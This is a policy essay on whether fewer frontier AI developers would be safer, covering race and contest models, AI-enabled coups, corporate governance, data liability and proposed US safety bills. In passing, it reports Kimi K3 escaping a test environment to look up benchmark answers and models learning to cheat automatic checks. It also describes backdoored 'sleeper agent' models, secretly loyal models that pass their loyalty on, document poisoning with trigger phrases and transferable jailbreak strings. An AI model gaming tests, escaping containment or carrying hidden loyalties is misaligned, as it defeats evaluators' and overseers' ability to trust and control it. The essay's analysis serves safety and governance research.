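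Another standard model is less favourable to the argument for fewer developers. In a contest of the kind economist Gordon Tullock analysed in 1980, each competitor's chance of winning a prize equals its share of the total effort. In equilibrium, each of n competitors spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize's value, which is 25 percent with two competitors and 9 percent with ten. If that effort comes at the expense of safety, each developer sacrifices more safety when there are two than when there are ten.

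Total effort still rises with the number of competitors, from 50 percent of the prize with two to 90 percent with ten. This total matters more than each developer's effort if any developer can cause a disaster, as in the unilateralist's curse. But if only the winner can cause one, as in the race model, two developers competing hard could be worse than ten competing less intensely.

Laboratory experiments give more support to the idea that small numbers help. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004), people played firms in a Cournot market, the kind used in the entry model. Pairs sometimes held back output to keep the price up, which is similar to two developers agreeing to slow down. Groups of three produced about as much as the theory predicts, and groups of four or five never held back. This suggests that going from ten developers to five would do little for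 cooperation, while going from four to two might do a lot. The players had much less at stake than AI developers do, but they also had to cooperate without talking, whereas the heads of AI companies can talk to each other.

Reducing enmity between developers may lower the risk of disaster almost as much as reducing their number. In the race model with public capabilities and µ = 2, five teams at full enmity have a 67 percent chance of disaster. Removing three teams cuts this to 42 percent, and keeping all five but halving their enmity cuts it to 45 percent. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing technology and forming joint projects. OpenAI and Anthropic made a small start in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's public models for safety problems that the developer's own tests had missed (Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI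 Model Safety* (2025)). If every developer tested every other developer's models, two companies would need two evaluations and ten would need 90.

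## The argument that fewer frontier developers would be more dangerous

The case for fewer developers assumes that the remaining ones would use their position responsibly. A handful of people would control the world's most capable AI, and if they misused it, the worst outcome would be a seizure of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. They worry about coups by heads of government and military commanders as well as by AI executives.

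### How AI could help someone seize power

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs help from many other people, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle.

The most direct danger is that once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials, a ruler can use machines trained to obey the ruler personally in place of people who might refuse an order.

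Someone inside a developer could also secretly train a model to serve that person's interests, in a way that ordinary tests miss. The model would behave normally until, for example, an army used it to control robots. If developers used the model to help build later ones, it could pass this hidden loyalty on to them.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this idea in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Staying loyal to a person across many situations is far more complicated than responding to one trigger, so the experiment shows only that safety training can leave hidden behaviour in place.

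A few people could have exclusive access to the best systems, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. If AI had largely automated AI research, a lead of several months might make a few executives or officials much better at hacking, weapons design and planning than anyone who tried to stop them.

### Why the number of developers matters

If one company supplied all advanced AI, a ruler who wanted systems that would obey illegal orders would need to win over or coerce only that company. If several companies supplied the army, the police and the courts, some of their systems would probably still refuse such orders. But this protection also depends on governments buying from more than one developer, because an army can buy everything from a single developer even in a market of ten.

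Competition can also make a developer's refusal less effective. In February 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government moved to stop using its models. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, though it said the agreement included similar limits. The more developers a government can choose from, the more likely it is to find one that will accept a given demand.

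The argument is stronger for hidden loyalties. If three developers split the market equally, a hidden loyalty in one developer's model reaches a third of the products built on frontier AI. Detecting it may also require another model of similar ability. A monopolist's auditors might have to rely on the model they suspect, or on a much weaker one.

A company also keeps exclusive access to its model for longer when no rival is close behind. This conflicts with the argument that a long lead lets a company slow down, because a six-month lead that gives a careful company time to test its model would also give a reckless one time to use it against everybody else.

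More developers mean more people who might try to seize power. Suppose the leaders of each developer have a 2 percent chance of trying. The chance that at least one group tries is about 6 percent with three developers and 18 percent with ten. If half of attempts would succeed against two rivals, the overall risk with three developers is about 3 percent. Ten developers would be safer only if rivals and the authorities could defeat at least 84 percent of attempts. Nobody knows these probabilities, but the argument for more developers depends on rivals being an effective defence, not just on how many there are.

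Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train their models to refuse to help with a coup, enforce that rule against their own executives, and have outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties. They also recommend that developers share their best systems with several independent groups, so that no small circle has exclusive access. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, which is impossible under a monopoly.

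### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's filing to go public shows how few people can control a frontier developer. Its seven co-founders hold a single special share through a company they own. As Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, this share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. It has no economic value, so a founder can give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how its votes are cast. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

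The main check on Anthropic's founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a kind of body few technology companies have. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its board. They include Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop some company decisions.

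But the trust is weaker than it appears. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), describes the board on 7 October, before the listing. The trust had filled only three of its four seats. Until it filled the fourth, its directors could not outvote the other three, one of whom, Dario Amodei, could break ties as chief executive. The agreement that governs the trust is secret, and the trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

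None of this suggests that Anthropic's founders want to seize power. The structure protects them from shareholders who might want to cut spending on safety, which is a danger in a listed company. But it protects them equally well if their own judgement is poor. Four of the seven founders can apparently decide how the special share votes, which in a market with three frontier developers gives four people a great deal of influence over the field.

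### Influence over the rules

Developers can gain power legally by shaping the law. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups lobby more effectively than large ones, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and has less reason to leave the work to others. Suppose a safety law would cost the industry $9 billion a year. If there were three equal developers, each would save $3 billion a year by blocking it, and could profitably pay for a lobbying campaign alone. With thirty, each would save only $300 million and might hope the others would pay.

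A more varied industry is also less likely to take a single position on regulation. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it, and after the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the disagreement made it harder for opponents to claim that no frontier developer could accept the rules. If the three companies that opposed the bill had been the only frontier developers, legislators would have heard only opposition from the industry.

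The number of developers also affects how credibly a government can threaten them, because a developer has less reason to obey if it knows that suspending its models would be too disruptive. If a regulator suspends the models of one of three equal suppliers, a third of customers lose their service, perhaps including hospitals and the government itself. With ten equal suppliers, only a tenth would lose service, and the other nine suppliers could take on those customers more easily.

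### One flaw in many products

A flaw in a frontier model affects every product built on it. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. A similar failure in a widely used AI model could be harder to notice, because the model might keep running but give subtly bad answers.

The table assumes that each developer has an equal market share and an independent 5 percent chance of a serious flaw in its model.

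| Developers | Average share of products affected | Chance of at least one flawed model | Chance that flaws affect more than half of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 0.0003% |

Having more developers replaces a few very large failures with many smaller ones, without reducing the average amount of damage. That is an improvement if society can recover from small failures but not large ones, as with a flaw in the software that controls a power grid. It makes things worse if a single flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe, as in the unilateralist's curse.

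Real models are not independent, because developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made open-weight models answer harmful requests, then tried the same strings on other companies' models. The strings worked in 66 percent of tests on Google's PaLM 2 but 2 percent on Anthropic's Claude 2. Variety among developers therefore gives some protection against shared flaws, but when models resemble each other, it gives much less than the table implies.

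### Testing by outsiders

Outside evaluators usually need a developer's permission to examine its unreleased models. If an evaluator works with three developers and one cuts it off for publishing criticism, it loses a third of its access, compared with a tenth if it worked with ten. A developer with few competitors also risks less by refusing an inspection, because dissatisfied customers have fewer alternatives. Rivals have the expertise to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to look for them.

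But competition hasn't made developers very open so far. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join the independent evaluator METR, complains that the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Several developers were competing hard when he wrote this. Companies hide their work from rivals as well as from the public, so adding more companies would not necessarily let outsiders see more.

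### Staff who object

Employees can refuse to help with something dangerous or tell others about it, which is one of the checks a would-be autocrat would want to remove by replacing them with AI. Both are easier when employees have somewhere else to work. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. The threat shows how much power an alternative employer gives staff, although here they used it against a board that was trying to control the chief executive.

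Several employees who objected in 2026 left without joining another frontier developer. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic over three years, resigned in September and said he was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, publicly agreed with him about the danger and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

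David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned from the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants and thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing models and then fixing the problems that appear "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

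On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged more staff to leave frontier AI companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He also rejects each company's claim that it alone would use advanced AI morally. If he is right, such a claim would not justify letting the market shrink to one company.

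The resignations fit the argument that staff need more places to go, since Coxon had already tried two of the leading developers and found neither acceptable. But they do not show that more developers would have satisfied him. Coxon said researchers continue with dangerous work because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and Benton also blames competition for too little spending on safety. Another frontier developer under the same pressure might be no better a choice for a worried employee. Independent evaluators and research groups could help more, because staff could leave the competing developers and still work on safety.

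### Developers founded for safety

Limiting frontier development to the companies already doing it in 2014 would also have kept out some of the developers that care most about safety. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, partly because its founders feared that Google would control advanced AI. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to emphasize safety more.

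Some of Anthropic's practices may have spread to its competitors. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. Outside researchers were recommending the same approach, so both companies might have adopted it anyway, but a competitor's working example probably made it harder to dismiss as impractical.

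One reply is that these entrants also made the race faster. OpenAI was supposed to counterbalance Google, but its release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google to speed up its own products. Anthropic now competes with both. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also expects it to slow development only if the rest of the industry does the same, though it will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not.

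A new developer that is much safer than its rivals can still increase the overall risk of disaster if the added competition makes the others less careful. Suppose three developers are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful AI, and each has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it does. A fourth developer joins, making all four equally likely to be first, and has only a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster if it is first. If the others don't change, the overall risk falls from 10 to 8 percent. But if competition raises each of their risks above about 12.7 percent, the overall risk rises above the original 10 percent.

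An entrant might avoid this by not racing. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit with no shareholders to satisfy, to build AI that is safe by design. It started in June 2025 with $30 million from philanthropic donors, according to Fortune (2025). The governments of Canada and Germany have since committed CAN$300 million, or more than $200 million, and Bengio plans to raise billions more. In the entry model, becoming a frontier developer costs $15 billion, so the two governments' money would cover little more than 1 percent of it. Critics doubt that his approach will work in practice and think it may arrive too late. The large developers could still adopt LawZero's methods, but they might have little commercial reason to do so.

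### Constraining a few developers

Some proposals accept that only a few organisations will build frontier AI and try to limit what they can do with it. The simplest of these is public oversight. Benton wants companies to disclose how quickly their capabilities are growing, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check that they meet minimum safety standards. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) describes an open letter that also asks for AI security breaches to be made public.

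Disclosure alone would not stop a coup. Inspectors would need to see models while companies are still using them internally, since exclusive access is most dangerous before release. They would also need the power to halt a model's use, and a backup supplier so that halting it would not be too disruptive. Employees would need a legal right to report directly to the inspectors.

The inspectors could not answer only to the head of government, because that person might be planning the coup. A legislature could appoint some of them and receive their reports directly, and courts could rule on orders to halt a model. But a government with a large majority might control all these institutions. An international regulator would add inspectors whom no single government could dismiss.

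A more ambitious proposal is a single project run jointly by several countries. Bengio cites an early precedent, Bernard Baruch's 1946 proposal to the United Nations to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed because the United States wanted inspections in place before it surrendered its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A joint AI project would face the same problem if the country with the best developers had to give up its lead before it trusted the others.

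*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) suggests a more successful model: Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States joined because it kept most of the control at first, with 61 percent of the votes in 1964. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 percent. A joint AI project could start the same way, but if powerful AI arrived within a few years, the leading country might still hold a majority at the most dangerous moment.

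To guard against a seizure of power, the project would need to prevent any one member from running the best models alone. It could require approval from several countries before anyone used a model for military work, and divide the computers and access keys so that no country could proceed without that approval. Each member would need its own experts to check the training for hidden loyalties. The project would also have to train at least two models separately, or one flaw could affect everything its members built.

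If China or the United States stayed out of the project, it would be one more competitor in the race. If every capable country joined and agreed to ban other frontier development, the race would end, but no rival would be left to expose the project's mistakes, and staff who objected would have no other frontier employer to move to. Member countries could reduce that danger by sending staff who kept their jobs at home, so that an engineer could refuse an order without losing a career.

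## Which developers data liability removes and what that does to safety

A developer's survival under data liability depends on its money, the data it already holds and where it trains. Judges in copyright cases do not consider how well a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. This weakens the view that fewer developers would be safer, which usually rests on the assumption that the careful ones would remain.

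### Who survives each kind of rule

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares the safety practices of nine AI companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very advanced AI. On a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A), Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), China's Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba (0.87), xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33).

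The table groups the nine by the traits that data liability rewards and averages their scores. The grouping by wealth is approximate.

| Trait that helps a developer survive | Developers with it | Average score | Developers without it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough money for a multibillion-dollar bill | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba, xAI | 1.63 | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.56 |
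| A large store of its users' data | Google, Meta, Alibaba, xAI | 1.21 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | 1.32 |
| A base outside the United States | Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.64 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | 1.78 |

Rich companies are more likely to survive large damages, and the rich companies in this group have better safety grades on average, perhaps partly because safety teams cost money. But Alibaba and xAI can also afford large bills, and they received a D- and an F. Wealth also changes quickly. Anthropic, which has the best grade today, was worth about $4 billion in October 2023. A $1.5 billion bill would have taken more than a third of its value then, and the company might not have survived.

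A licensing requirement favours companies with their own data. Among the American developers, Google, Meta and xAI have large collections of users' posts, and their safety scores average 1.33. Anthropic and OpenAI have much less of this data, and their scores average 2.47. Anthropic and OpenAI can now afford licences, so the requirement would probably make them less competitive rather than force them to close.

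Location matters most for safety if American liability slows only American developers, because the foreign companies scored much lower. Some of that gap may reflect how little those companies publish. The five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest scores, and answering is one of the institute's indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence.

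The index also doesn't measure how careful the developers kept out by liability would have been. Even the leaders scored no higher than a D+ on preventing catastrophe from very advanced AI, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some made pausing conditional on what competitors did, which gives some support to the view that fewer rivals would help safety.

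A company's attitude to copyright is a poor guide to its caution about AI. Anthropic and DeepSeek both used pirated books, yet Anthropic received the best safety grade and DeepSeek ranked second to last.

### Secrecy about training data

Data liability can also affect safety without changing the number of developers, because it gives developers a reason to hide what they trained on. Outside researchers need that information to interpret safety tests. Suppose a model would correctly answer 60 percent of a 200-question test it had never seen, but 50 of the questions and their answers were in its training data. It gets those 50 right, plus 90 of the other 150, and scores 70 percent. A researcher could correct the score by searching the training data, but outsiders usually don't have access to it.

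The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, identified unclear copyright law as a reason developers disclose so little about their data. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) added that this makes safety research by third parties harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that developers still often withhold information about training data, which can conceal unlicensed use and hampers safety audits.

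None of these reports measures how much of the secrecy comes from copyright. Developers also want to hide their choice of data from competitors. DeepSeek, which had little to fear from American courts, named the shadow library it had used but still got a D- for sharing information in the 2026 index. Removing the legal risk would make disclosure safer for developers without giving them much reason to disclose.

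Lawsuits also make some facts public. *Bartz*, for example, revealed Anthropic's library of pirated books. But court orders usually stop the plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing a defendant's data with anyone else, including safety researchers.

A final ruling on fair use, whichever side won, would let developers disclose data they had used lawfully or paid for. Publishing an old list of sources could still invite new claims over past copying. Copyright owners in the United States have three years to sue, and many courts start counting only when the owner discovers the copying or should have discovered it.

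Governments can require disclosure instead. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which scores developers on how much they reveal, suggests such a rule to offset the legal incentive for secrecy. The EU already requires developers to publish summaries of their training data on an official template. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. They must list the largest public datasets and the top 10 percent of crawled websites by volume, but not individual works. A newspaper can therefore learn whether a developer crawled its site, but a researcher can't learn whether the answers to a particular safety test were in the data.

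Confidential inspection would suit safety research better than public disclosure. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 would have federal evaluators examine training data and model weights, according to *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*. Evaluators could search the data for dangerous material without giving every copyright owner a list of works to sue over. Independent researchers would still be excluded unless the government let them take part.

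### Control over what models learn

Paying for data might make a developer more careful about what it contains. Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, shows how such care can help. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the skill to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

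Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version on 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3 percent, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 percent on the same test. The removal may therefore still have mattered, because the unfiltered version would have made freely available AI better at this kind of hacking and the released version did not.

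The test probably understates what filtering can do, because K3.1 Pro was built by further training K3 and kept what K3 had already learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training data from the start. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material much better than models with conventional safeguards did, and their other abilities did not suffer. The models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt.

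Neither project depended on buying data. A licence records who owns a text and what the buyer may do with it, which doesn't help a filter recognise what the text is about. A licensed archive could even be riskier than the average web page, since scientific publishers own many of the papers that someone trying to make a weapon would want. Copyright also matters little for the security tasks in reinforcement learning, because a developer can write those itself.

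Licensing could also improve safety indirectly. A developer that pays for each work has a reason to use fewer works, and can inspect a smaller collection more thoroughly. Good records also make it easier to find and remove a source that turns out to be dangerous. Licensing could protect against sabotage too, because it is harder to plant documents in a publisher's archive than on the open web. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

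The *International AI Safety Report* describes the tools for finding and filtering lawful data as underdeveloped. Better tools could label texts by whether their content is dangerous as well as by who owns them, but a developer worried only about lawsuits would have no reason to label dangerous content.

### Liability as a brake on progress

Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might welcome data liability whatever it does to competition. Licence fees leave developers less money for computing power, and a shortage of usable text could hold models back. More time would help safety researchers even if the delay happened for reasons unrelated to safety.

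The financial effect is likely to be small. Suppose a frontier developer has a fixed budget of $15 billion, spends nearly all of it on computing, and would normally use four times as much computing power each year, roughly the industry's growth rate in the early 2020s. If a data bill takes a share *d* of the budget, the delay in months is

12 × ln(1/(1 − *d*))/ln 4

A $1.5 billion bill takes a tenth of the budget and delays the developer by just under a month, while a $5 billion bill delays it by about three and a half months. Neither slows later progress unless the bills grow as fast as the budget.

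A ban on unlicensed training would have a larger effect, but developers have substitutes for much of the text they would lose. Synthetic data made up about 40 percent of the training mix for Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, though it also trained on web pages and books. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which had helped generate the synthetic data, on graduate-level science questions. Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the new model's gains to using much more computing power for this later training on the same base model. The score on the company's long programming test rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent.

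Some of these substitutes could create new safety problems. A model rewarded for passing automatic checks can learn to cheat on them. In August, K3 escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, although nobody has shown that this kind of training caused this.

Learning from another model's output helps followers more than leaders, because the leader has no better model to copy. If liability slowed American developers by two months while Chinese developers kept copying their models, a six-month American lead could shrink to four. In the race model, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. Liability that applies in only one country could therefore increase the danger even while it slows the most advanced models.

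Data liability can also slow safer projects more than dangerous ones. A company that trains a translation model on a million unlicensed novels owes far more than one that trains a hacking model on openly licensed code.

### Rules aimed at dangerous models

Safety laws can be based on what a model can do. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

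Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Testing before internal use would cover the period when a few executives could have exclusive access to a very capable system. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

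The SAFE draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs it uses. Unlike a copyright judgment, such a limit could apply to every developer the law covers and last as long as the danger did. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That liability would encourage precautions because a safer model would cost its developer less, whereas copyright damages don't depend on how safe the model is.

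Under these rules, Google's scanned books and Meta's user posts would not help either company pass a safety test. A new developer would not need to buy an archive to compete. The government could also apply the rules to foreign models offered in the United States, wherever they were trained, though it would struggle to recall weights that people had already downloaded.

A recent case suggests that such rules can affect even the leading developers. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release, citing national security. Anthropic's money, customers and top safety grade did not exempt the model.

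Safety rules can still favour large companies, because testing and paperwork are mostly fixed costs. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but they have to choose a threshold. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that David Sacks objects to a draft that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model, because he thinks it would eventually cover many start-ups. He has a point about the threshold, since reaching it takes about $14 million of computing. A modern AI chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so 10²⁵ calculations take roughly 7 million chip-hours, priced here at $2 an hour.

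A revenue threshold would spare those start-ups but could also exempt a dangerous one. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a forum post about another draft, gives the example of Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded company with no revenue. Exempting models that pass a cheap test for dangerous abilities would spare harmless start-ups without exempting dangerous ones, provided the test was reliable.

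Large developers also try to influence these laws. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) describes it as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably likely to make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Under an approval system, an official who can block a model can also demand favours for approving it. Published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce that risk.

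The SAFE draft's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.
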